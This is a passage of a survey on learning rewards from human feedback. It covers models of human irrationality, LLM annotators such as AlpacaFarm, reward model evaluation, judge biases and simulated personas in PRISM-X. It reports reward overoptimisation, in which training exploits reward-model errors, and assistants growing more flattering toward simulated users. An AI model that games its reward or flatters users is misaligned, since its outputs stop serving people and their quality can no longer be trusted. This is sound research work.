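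In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much a bias matters if the learner knows exactly what the bias is. They created eight kinds of irrational agent by changing one part at a time of the standard equation for optimal planning. Each agent acted in small random environments, and the learner had to infer which of 64 possible rewards the agent was pursuing. For seven of the eight kinds, the learner did better with an agent that was irrational to some degree than with a perfectly rational one.

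Mistakes can reveal more about a person's goals than rational behaviour does, because rational behaviour can be the same for different goals. In one driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like speed, so the mistake reveals the preference. However, this advantage disappears if the learner has the wrong model. Treating a systematically biased agent as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Knowing the right kind of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming noise.

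Chan and colleagues tested no real people because, they explain, an experimenter cannot assign someone a bias. Their most encouraging results assume that the learner knows the bias exactly, so those results are an upper limit. The helpful biases need not be ones that people have. For example, one setting, n, was meant to represent the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their power over random events. Values of n above 1 correspond to it, but the best result came at 0.1, where the agent treats the possible outcomes as almost equally likely, which is nearly the opposite of the human bias.

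A simpler option is to keep the usual formula and fit β to each kind of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) does this with a calibration phase, in which the person pursues a known goal and the learner estimates β from how often they err. In simulated demonstrations, a fitted β worked better than the default of 1 for agents that were short-sighted or gave most weight to the most intense moment. It did not help with agents that overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, a learner given the true bias often did much better.

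They also found that it is safer to set β too low than too high. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options whose true rewards differ by 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 gives this mistake a probability of 27%, while one that assumes β = 5 gives it 0.7%. The second learner therefore treats a single mistake as about 40 times stronger evidence against the true reward.

Ghosal and colleagues tested only seven real people. Each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. The fitted β did better than the default on the demonstrations, where slippery controls made mistakes likely. It made little difference on the comparisons, which people found easy. The simulated finding therefore held for these seven people, but both options used the same formula with different values of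 β, so the study did not test whether another formula would describe them better.

### How much error the learner can tolerate

All of these learners depend on an assumption that behaviour alone cannot confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), and Shah and colleagues give a short version of the argument. Any reward fits the person's behaviour perfectly if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always does what the person did, so further observation cannot rule the pair out. Someone who always orders tea may like tea and be good at getting what they like, or hate tea and be consistently bad at avoiding it. Preferring the simpler explanation does not solve the problem, because the implausible explanation can be about as simple as the sensible one.

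The learner therefore needs information from outside the observed choices. In one approach, Shah and colleagues assumed that people are close to optimal, and in another they gave the learner some tasks with known rewards. In a simulation the experimenter always has this information, because they wrote both the reward and the bias, but with real people someone has to supply it and justify it.

No formula will describe people exactly, so it matters how much a small error in the formula can distort the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one pessimistic result and one optimistic one. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

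The pessimistic result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as you like, but for whom the squared error in the learner's inferred reward is more than half the largest possible between any two candidate rewards. The proof constructs a person who is unusually likely to take exactly the actions in the data and otherwise behaves almost as the model predicts. The change covers such a narrow range of actions that the person's overall divergence from the model stays tiny, but the learner sees only those actions. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

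Their optimistic result rules out cases like this with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the assumed reward moves away from its best-fitting value, the logarithm of the probability of the observed behaviour must fall at an increasing rate. It cannot level off or form a second peak. A constant c measures how sharply it curves. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

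(2 / c) × (average divergence between the person and the model)

If a better model halves the divergence, the limit on the error halves too. The proof also assumes that no other reward fits the data as well as the correct one, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the log-concavity condition can fail even in simple navigation tasks.

In a matched simulation the divergence is zero, so under the formula the human model adds no error, whatever the value of c. To apply the formula to real people, we would need to know both c and how far people depart from the model.

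Hong and colleagues made one attempt with human data, in which ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. (The acknowledgements thank members of the team's laboratory and wider research group for the demonstrations.) The researchers trained one program on all the games to imitate the players. They then changed the learner's model of the player in stages, from near-perfect play to that program, and the error in the inferred reward shrank. This is encouraging, but the simulated human was a single average of ten people, and each change moved the model directly towards the right answer, whereas real attempts to improve a model of people could also change it without bringing it any closer.

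In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate work out which wrong assumptions the standard models can tolerate. A learner that assumes noisy choice with the wrong β gets the scale of the reward wrong, but still ranks all possible behaviours correctly. More generally, a learner that assumes noisy choice can still find the best behaviour if the person's most frequent action in every situation is the best one, whatever pattern the person's errors follow. The standard models do not tolerate a wrong assumption about how much the person discounts the future, or about how actions affect the world.

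Hong and colleagues' learner coped well with short-sighted agents, but it had only one number to find, such as the value of reaching the goal or the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to take any form, which leaves many more ways to explain the same behaviour. A simulated test with a one-number reward may therefore make a learner look more robust than it would be with a more complicated reward.

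The mismatch between partial return and regret is fairly mild. In a follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied what a partial-return learner learns from regret labels. It learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and treats this as the reward. The best action in every situation then scores zero and all others score less, so an agent that maximises these scores still behaves correctly.

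In practice the estimates contain errors, which can make the agent too eager or too reluctant to finish a task. The researchers compared using the estimates as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action, and the results differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. All the labels were synthetic. If people choose roughly by regret, this may explain why methods based on partial return have worked so well on human data. It also means a method's success with people is weak evidence that its formula describes how they choose.

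### Tests that escape the circle

Changing β or adding more labels does not make a matched test less circular, because the teacher still uses the learner's formula. A simple improvement is to test several learners with each of several teachers, as Knox and colleagues did, and to report the result for every combination. If one method does best with every teacher, its lead does not depend on a teacher that shares its assumptions. If the best method changes with the teacher, the simulation does not show which method is better, and the researcher needs to find out which teacher is most like the intended users.

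Someone other than the learner's designer should choose some of the teachers, because the designer may unintentionally pick only biases that the method can handle. Another team could write these teachers and keep the formulas secret until the learner is finished. Researchers could also fit a teacher to human choices. For example, the weights that Knox and colleagues estimated from their 50 participants would give a teacher that matches neither partial return nor regret. That teacher would still describe only one task and one group of people, so anyone using it should check its predictions on people whose choices were not used to set the weights.

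The most informative way to avoid this problem is to teach real people a reward and hide it from the learner. The experimenter can then score the result exactly, as in a simulation, but the participants decide how to choose based on the reward. Knox and colleagues spent $2,145 on their human experiments, so cost is not a strong reason to skip this step for small tasks. The drawback is that participants pursue an assigned goal, and they may be more consistent about points in a delivery game than about what they want for themselves.

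## Language models in place of human annotators

A language model acting as annotator doesn't choose by a written formula that the learning method could also assume, but nobody knows in advance how its choices will differ from people's. For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues therefore trained and evaluated the same methods twice, once with language models as annotators and once with crowdworkers. The models they used date from 2023, and nobody seems to have published a full repeat with stronger ones.

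### How AlpacaFarm imitates crowdworkers

Every method started from the same model, the open LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. This model wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and annotators picked the better one.

Each of the 13 simulated annotators combined a model with a prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format and in the examples they contained, and two of the GPT-4 prompts asked the model to prefer long or short answers. To imitate the inconsistency of individual people, the researchers reversed a random 25% of the training labels.

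Reversing a quarter of the labels has the same effect as replacing half of them with coin flips. An annotator that matches the human majority 65% of the time would then match it only 57.5% of the time. But the reversals favour neither answer, so they do not change which system wins more often on average. Dubois and colleagues did not reverse any labels when they judged the finished systems.

Of 34 crowdworkers who applied through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the team kept 16 who agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. They later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Random clicking would produce that result, so the decision was probably right, but it means the human annotators were selected partly for agreement with one of the models used to simulate annotators.

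### Whether the rankings matched

The table shows how often annotators preferred each system's answers to those of Davinci003. PPO trains the assistant by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Best-of-1024 generates 1,024 answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest, and expert iteration fine-tunes the assistant on answers chosen in a similar way. Binary FeedME fine-tunes the assistant on the winning answers without a reward model. For these four methods, simulated annotators provided the training preferences and judged the answers in the first column, and crowdworkers did both in the second. For the other systems, only the judges differ between the columns.

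| System | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| LLaMA fine-tuned on 10,000 examples (the starting point) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3 | 6.5 |

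The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means they are identical, around 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Without the four systems that the team did not train, the correlation is 0.94, but this is based on only six systems.

People and the simulated annotators ranked two adjacent pairs of models in opposite orders. People preferred the model trained on 10,000 examples to the one trained on 52,000, while the simulated annotators preferred the latter. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so both of these gaps could be due to chance. In the other pair, people put PPO 2 points ahead of ChatGPT, which could also be chance, but the simulated annotators put ChatGPT almost 15 points ahead.

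The size of the improvements carried over less consistently than the ranking of the methods. PPO's gain over the starting point was 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with people. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation but only 1.4 with people. Binary FeedME made no difference in simulation, but with people it did 6.4 points worse than the starting point. PPO also lost to Davinci003 more often than it won in simulation, but won more often than it lost with people. A researcher could have used AlpacaFarm to choose correctly which method to try first, but not to predict whether the result would beat Davinci003.

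The team also developed two other methods but left them out of the human test because they did badly during development, so nobody knows whether people would also have ranked them low.

### Agreement with people and overoptimisation

It seems natural to require that simulated annotators agree with people on individual answers if both are to rank methods the same way. A single GPT-4 prompt would have met that standard, since one matched the majority of three people 68% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth person and 65% for the 13 simulated annotators together.

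Dubois and colleagues found, however, that overoptimisation did not appear when a single GPT-4 prompt replaced the human annotators. With human labels, pushing the learned reward higher improved the assistant at first and then made it worse. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 training steps. With best-of-n, people liked the best of 16 candidate answers about as much as the best of 1,024. With labels and judgements from the single prompt, the win rates kept rising, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, although people preferred PPO. Someone relying on this simulation would have trained for too long and chosen the wrong method.

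The explanation seems to be how consistent the annotators are. One person's label differed from the majority of other people's 35% of the time. The equivalent figure for the single GPT-4 prompt was 10%. A reward model can learn a consistent annotator's preferences well from 10,000 labels, so further optimisation has few errors to exploit. With inconsistent labels, the reward model picks up accidental patterns, and training eventually produces answers that score well only because of those patterns.

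Overoptimisation appeared when the researchers randomly reversed 25% of the labels from the single prompt, but not when they used all 13 annotators without the reversals. Most of the effect therefore came from random noise, and the pool of annotators contributed little.

But the researchers tried reversal rates of 0%, about 17%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced overoptimisation. The resemblance to the human curves is therefore a fit to known results. This choice also weakens the ranking result somewhat, because the noiseless prompt had put best-of-1024 ahead of PPO and the researchers knew that people did not.

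The right amount of noise probably depends on the raters and the task. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses a program to flag suspicious labels in public datasets, and it flagged under 4% in one human-labelled collection, 39% in another and 48% in a third. These figures are rough because the program cannot distinguish a careless label from an unusual opinion, but no single noise level would suit all three collections.

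Random reversals, like those of B-Pref's Mistake teacher, are also a crude model of human error because they affect obvious choices as often as close ones. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses Bradley-Terry errors instead, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) applies the same formula to scores from a large reward model trained on real human feedback. These scores have some basis in human judgement, but the errors again follow a pattern that many learners assume.

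Newer language models still agree with each other more than people do. In *TaP* (2025), agreement was close to 80% among people and above 90% among models. A researcher who switches to a better model without adding noise may therefore get the same misleading curves that the single GPT-4 prompt produced.

Common checks on annotators and reward models could miss the problem. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators, based on whether it represents the group at least as well as a single member does. The single GPT-4 prompt might well pass. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reversing a growing share of training labels hardly changes the reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark, up to a point, although the model's confidence falls. The damage shows only when someone optimises hard against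 the reward model.

### Using the simulated labels to train a product

Dubois and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer skips human labels altogether. They had crowdworkers compare Davinci003 with assistants trained in simulation.

| Assistant | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55 |
| Best-of-16 on human labels | 51 |
| PPO on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt | 50 |
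| Starting point | 44 |
| PPO on the noisy simulated labels | 43 |

Training on the noisy labels, which had reproduced the human ranking, did not improve the assistant at all. Training on the cleaner labels, which had hidden overoptimisation, produced about half the gain of training on human labels. A developer therefore has to decide what the simulation is for, because noise makes it more useful for trying out an experiment before running it with people but less useful as a source of training data.

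The simulation did not give the right settings for training on human labels. PPO has a penalty for moving too far from the starting point, and the best weight for it was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. One reason is that the scale of the learned reward changes with the labels, so the same penalty can be mild in one case and severe in the other. The team searched for settings again when they trained on human labels, and the close match in rankings depends on that search. Copying the simulated settings into a human experiment could produce a different ranking.

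### Ranking chatbots and training them need different judges

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues asked a similar question about reward models, which also stand in for human raters. They used nine reward models to label training data for the assistant Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained a copy of it on each set of labels. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies.

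The researchers compared cheap tests to see which would have predicted the votes. One candidate was accuracy, meaning how often a reward model picks the same answer as a person. Another was rank correlation, meaning how closely the model's ranking of 20 well-known chatbots matches people's ranking. Accuracy was the best predictor, while rank correlation had almost no predictive value. The table shows five of the nine reward models, with their results from both tests on difficult prompts.

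| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Rank correlation | Arena score of the trained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.93 | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 0.86 | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 0.69 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 0.95 | 1173 |

The untrained assistant scored 1178. Skywork's Gemma-based model ranked the chatbots almost perfectly, yet training on its labels did not improve on that score. A ranking averaged over thousands of answers can be right even if many individual choices are wrong, but training uses the individual choices. Accuracy is also an imperfect guide. Nemotron and OffsetBias had nearly equal accuracy, but the assistants trained on their labels scored 28 points apart.

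Frick and colleagues wanted labels that produce a good assistant, and AlpacaFarm's results agree with theirs about which labels do so, since the more accurate GPT-4 labels produced the better assistant. Accuracy, measured as agreement with people, was misleading in AlpacaFarm only as a sign that training would behave as it does with human labels.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's performance in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average performance did. They suggest that training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. These results all come from one starting model and one training method, DPO, which learns from a fixed set of pairs. Methods that keep generating new answers have more opportunity to exploit such weaknesses, so the best predictor might differ for them.

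### Preferences for position, length and familiar text

The weaknesses of language-model judges are partly predictable. The simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm often preferred whichever answer came first. Position bias is still common, although its direction and strength vary. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges in five languages and found that, on average, they preferred the first answer in every language. When asked about overall quality, the judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 16% of comparisons, and whichever came second in both orders in 5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly prefers the second position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping two summaries changed its verdict in 908 cases, and in 794 of these it had picked whichever summary came second both times.

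Answer order usually affects stronger models less. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges by how far the first answer's win rate departs from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Order can still affect a strong model's judgments when the answers are long. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset when the two answers were swapped.

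Researchers can largely neutralise this bias by randomising the order of the answers, as Dubois and colleagues did, or by asking twice with the order swapped. Randomising turns the bias into noise. If position alone decides a fifth of the comparisons, about a tenth of the labels will be wrong, but the errors will not favour any method. The bias would do more harm if one method's answers always came first.

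Length is harder to deal with because people also prefer long answers. In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. Both also preferred answers with lists, people 69% of the time and the simulated annotators 63%. A simulation meant to predict people's choices should reproduce these preferences, so the useful figure is the difference between the model and people. *PRIMEAPE* reports that GPT-4o-mini favours longer answers 11 points more than people do, while the small models Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favour them about 2 points less.

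Training amplified the preference for longer answers. The starting assistant in AlpacaFarm wrote 278 characters on average. After PPO, the average was 500 to 680 characters with human labels and 640 to 860 with simulated labels, depending on how long training lasted. Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether the answers had also become more accurate. When asked who made Berlin, the assistant trained on simulated labels claimed that the Romans had conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium", and the one trained on human labels claimed that Otto von Bismarck had been its mayor.

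Language models also tend to favour their own writing. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), researchers now separate bias from quality using a reference verdict from people or from models that wrote neither answer. The bias can extend to related models, so using a different judge from the same company may not remove it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measures this family preference separately, adjusting for quality.

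The simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm may have favoured OpenAI models. All 13 ran on OpenAI models, and four of them ran on Davinci003, the opponent in every comparison. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had win rates about 9 points higher in simulation than with people, while the starting assistant, which was the same model in both evaluations, had a win rate 8 points lower. Davinci001 is an exception, because it is also from OpenAI but did worse in simulation. Such favouritism does little harm when every method starts from the same model, but it could decide the result when the assistants come from different families.

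Adding more judges does not necessarily help. *CARE* (2026) warns that the biases of several models can compound when researchers combine their scores. Dubois and colleagues simulated annotators with 13 prompts on three models and found that they varied mainly by model, so they were much less varied than 13 people would be.

### Asking people only about the doubtful cases

If model labels are mostly right and their errors follow patterns, a small number of human labels might be enough to correct them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way of finding the labels most worth checking:

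1. A language model labels every pair of answers.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and sort the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each label.
3. They reverse the labels it disagrees with most, and ask people about the next most doubtful group.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, counted several times over, together with the model labels that look safe. Then they repeat the process.

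The tests used HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and TL;DR, a collection of summaries. The existing human labels stood in for human annotators. GPT-4o's labels matched them 74.7% of the time on HH-RLHF and 78.8% on TL;DR. With human labels for 6% to 7% of the data, the reward models reached 89.6% on HH-RLHF and 88.0% on TL;DR. Repeating the process without any human labels brought almost no improvement, so the gain came from the human labels.

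The researchers then trained assistants on the corrected labels and measured how often each beat its starting point. On HH-RLHF, a conversation dataset, the win rate was 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels, 55.7% with human labels and 58.1% with the mixture. On TL;DR, a summary dataset, the corresponding rates were 59.2%, 60.2% and 62.3%. Model labels alone were nearly as good as human labels for summaries but did not improve the assistant in conversations, which suggests checking each new task separately.

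The mixture's lead over purely human labels is less convincing, because the judge in this last test was another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues attribute the lead to removing noisy labels, but labels filtered through a model may instead lead to answers that language model judges rate more highly. Only a test with human judges could distinguish between these explanations.

### Later comparisons with people

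Several studies have checked parts of AlpacaFarm's claim with newer models or for other purposes. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) is the closest, because it compares training methods. In a small test on HH-RLHF, human and model judges agreed on the direction of all six comparisons. However, the baselines included training on random labels, which any sensible judge should rank last. The human and model judges also evaluated the same trained assistants, so the test covers only the evaluation half of what Dubois and colleagues did.

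*EIBench* (2026) ranks finished assistants by how well they handle emotional conversations. The rankings from two language-model simulators correlated with a ranking by people at 0.82 and 0.70. Most of the disagreement came from a few assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, did worse with people, apparently because it often spoke like an outside helper. These correlations are noticeably lower than AlpacaFarm's, though the task is subtler than following simple instructions.

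A simulation can also predict which raters will benefit from a change. Tests with simulated annotators suggested that *DxHF*, the interface that breaks long texts into separate claims, would help most when raters were unreliable. In a later test with 160 people, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, and by slightly more among the 138 who were less than fully certain of their answers. This matched the direction of the prediction, but the simulation could not have predicted that people would need an extra 18 seconds per comparison.

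*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable result. It compares the answers language models write as popular with the answers people voted for. The researchers collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes, and asked language models to write an answer for each level. A program scored every answer for logic, emotion and expression, and the researchers trained predictors to predict each answer's level from these scores.

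| Predictor trained on | Tested on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers | Synthetic answers | 0.947 |
| Real answers | Synthetic answers | 0.759 |
| Synthetic answers | Real answers | −0.073 |

The predictor trained on synthetic answers was almost perfect on other synthetic answers but useless on real ones. When generating answers meant to get more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. On the real sites, votes were more strongly associated with emotion and striking expression, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning. Language models used directly as judges also ranked the real answers poorly, with average correlations between −0.13 and 0.18.

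This is strong evidence against testing only on synthetic data, since the first row shows no sign of the failure in the third. It is weaker evidence about annotators, because votes depend on when an answer appeared and who saw it, and even a predictor trained on real answers reached a correlation of only 0.36. When Zhang and colleagues showed 100 people an ordinary AI answer beside a matched real one, they chose the AI answer 60.4% of the time. The same language model could therefore stand in reasonably well for a paid rater comparing two answers but poorly for a reader deciding what to upvote.

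## Language models playing particular people

The annotators in AlpacaFarm only had to imitate a typical rater. A personalised method tries to learn what one particular person likes, so its designers need many simulated people who want different things.

### Why personalisation relies on simulated people

Few researchers test personalised methods on the people who would use them. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. Eighteen used datasets with synthetic users and 17 used language models as judges, but only two included studies with real end users.

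One reason researchers have language models play particular people is that suitable data is scarce. Many preference datasets record which answer won but not who chose it. It also helps to have many people judge the same pair of answers, because researchers can then separate differences between people from differences between questions. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out that most datasets lack this overlap. Even PRISM, which links every choice to a person, lacks it because participants wrote their own questions. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to supply the missing judgements, which gave them 50 simulated preferences per question.

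Personalised methods are also harder to test on real people. Any competent rater can judge an ordinary answer, but only the user knows whether a personalised one suits them, so the people who supplied the training data have to come back for the test.

### What a profile tells a language model

The description in persona conditioning may include a person's age, job and country, their own account of their values, or examples of their earlier choices. Its weights stay the same, so the model predicts the person's preferences from this description and from what it has learned about people in general.

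Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, compared language models' choices with those of the real people they were playing. With two options to choose from, GPT-4 matched 73% of the choices in PRISM and 64% of the answers in an opinion survey. Dong and colleagues attribute the errors largely to what they call persona sparsity, meaning that a profile often leaves out whatever matters for the question. For example, a profile may say that someone is a doctor when the question is about what they like to drink.

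The profiles probably contributed little to the 73%. When the researchers cut each PRISM profile down to its least important feature, GPT-4 still matched 73% of the choices. On the opinion survey, the same cut lowered the figure from 63% to 59%. GPT-4 was apparently picking the answer that most people would like. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models. Without any information about the user, the best ones picked the preferred answer 70% to 75% of the time, while a judge given the user's actual criteria was right about 98% of the time. A simulated individual should therefore have to beat a judge that knows nothing about the person, not just chance.

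People also struggle with thin profiles. Dong and colleagues showed crowdworkers the survey profiles and asked them to predict 300 answers. The majority vote of three crowdworkers was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. In a very small test in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), language models with personas agreed with human judges 90% of the time on ordinary prompts but 50% of the time on personalised ones. The human judges agreed with each other 40% of the time on the personalised prompts. A stronger model may not help much in such cases, because the description may not contain the answer.

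Asking the model how certain it is can at least identify the easier cases. GPT-4 matched 90% of the PRISM choices for which it put its certainty at 80 or more out of 100. But these were only 120 of 991 choices, so a researcher who kept only those would be testing on a small and unusually predictable part of the data.

### Four assistants and 530 returning participants

The most thorough comparison of real people with simulations of the same people is PRISM-X, by Kirk and colleagues. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries had described themselves for PRISM, talked with chatbots and rated the answers. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four assistants:

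- **Base:** the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model.
- **Pooled training:** the same model after further training on the preferences of all PRISM participants together.
- **Personalised training:** the same model after training on the same preferences, but with a learned code for each participant. The code takes up as much of the input as ten word-pieces would. It is a weighted mix of components that all participants share, so the model can apply what it learns from one person to others.
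- **Prompting:** a Llama model with a written profile of the participant in its instructions. Depending on the participant, the profile contained demographics alone or also a summary of their past choices, and the model was either the 8B version or a larger one.

Each participant had four rounds of conversations, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of the four assistants and picked the best. They then talked with all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each from 0 to 100. The assistants had anonymous labels and appeared in random positions.

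| Assistant | Best opening reply (% of rounds) | Final rating compared with base |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8 | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5 | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0 | 0 |
| Prompting | 17.7 | −3.6 |

Training on people's preferences clearly helped, but adapting to the individual added little. The personalised assistant's final rating was only 1.5 points above the pooled one's, and the difference in how often people ranked each first was not statistically significant. Participants said they would pay 10 cents more for a weekly subscription to the personalised assistant than to the pooled one.

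Kirk and colleagues suggest that many preferences are shared, and that the pooled model may already adapt to people indirectly. If participants came back with the same interests and style as in 2023, the model could respond to those without knowing who was writing. The poor result for prompting is weaker evidence about the technique in general, because the models were small and the prompted assistants wrote the shortest replies, while participants tended to choose longer ones.

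### GPT-4o in the participants' places

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, playing each participant based on their PRISM profile. In one version, it read the real participant's four conversations and then ranked the assistants. In the other, it held its own conversations with all four assistants before ranking them.

The researchers used the Plackett-Luce model to compare the overall results. It extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings and gives each assistant a single score. They used Kendall's τ to compare individual rankings. Four assistants form six pairs, and τ is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by six. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones. The last column gives the ceiling, which is how well each participant's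 own ratings agree with their ranking.

| | GPT-4o reads the real conversations | GPT-4o holds its own | Participant's self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with overall human scores | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Average Kendall's τ | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Same favourite (% of rounds) | 40 | 32 | 69 |

The overall scores match almost perfectly, although each correlation is based on only four assistants. The individual rankings match poorly. A τ of 0.57 means that 79% of pairs are in the same order. For GPT-4o, 61% of pairs are in the same order when it read the real conversations and 56% when it had its own conversations. Random ranking would give 50%.

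Even the nearly perfect correlations don't settle whether personalised training works better than pooled training, which is the most important question for personalisation. The version of GPT-4o that held its own conversations ranked the four assistants in the same order as people did. The version that read the real conversations had a slightly higher correlation, but ranked pooled training above personalised training. This is not a serious error, since the difference among people was small, but a researcher who saw only that simulation would have concluded that adapting to individuals did not help at all.

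Random ranking is also an easy baseline to beat, because some assistants were more popular than others. Based on the published odds of each assistant coming first, a program that gave the overall human ranking for every participant would have a τ of roughly 0.2 and name the right favourite about a third of the time. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it named the right favourite more often than this program would, but its full rankings were no better. When it held its own conversations, it did no better than the program on either measure.

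The ceiling of 0.57 measures how well participants' ratings agree with their rankings. Participants gave both together, about conversations they had just finished, so the figure does not measure how stable their preferences are over time. The ceiling is a reasonable target for a simulator that reads the same conversations. A simulator that holds its own conversations judges different text, so even a perfect copy of the participant might not reach 0.57. Nobody measured how similarly the participants would have ranked the assistants after a second set of conversations.

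Part of the error came from the order in which GPT-4o saw the assistants. Without any bias, each position would win 25% of the time, and people came close to this, choosing the first assistant 24% of the time and the last 29%. GPT-4o chose the first 34% of the time and the last 15% when it read the real conversations, and 45% and 7% when it held its own conversations. Because the order was random, this bias favoured no assistant overall, which helps explain how the simulation could get so many individuals wrong and still rank the assistants nearly correctly.

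### Different conversations

GPT-4o also talked about different topics than the participants did, and tended to choose familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only the participants brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, immigration to the UK, or news from after GPT-4o's training data ends. GPT-4o may avoid the first three because of its safety training. The simulated users also resembled each other much more than the participants did. The difference was largest for emotional wellbeing, where the participants' conversations varied most. A test on these simulated users would cover only a narrow part of what people bring to an assistant.

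Kirk and colleagues had another language model score every user's side of the conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits.

| Trait | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and excessive agreement | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Repeating phrases from the profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.3 | 2.3 |

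Most real users never flattered the assistant. They wrote short, imperfect messages, while GPT-4o wrote polished paragraphs that included details from the profile.

In response, the assistants were more flattering (by 0.4 points), more specific (by 0.9) and more opinionated (by 1.3) with simulated users than with real ones. A simulated user can therefore distort a test even if its final judgement is sound, because it is judging behaviour that real users would not have prompted.

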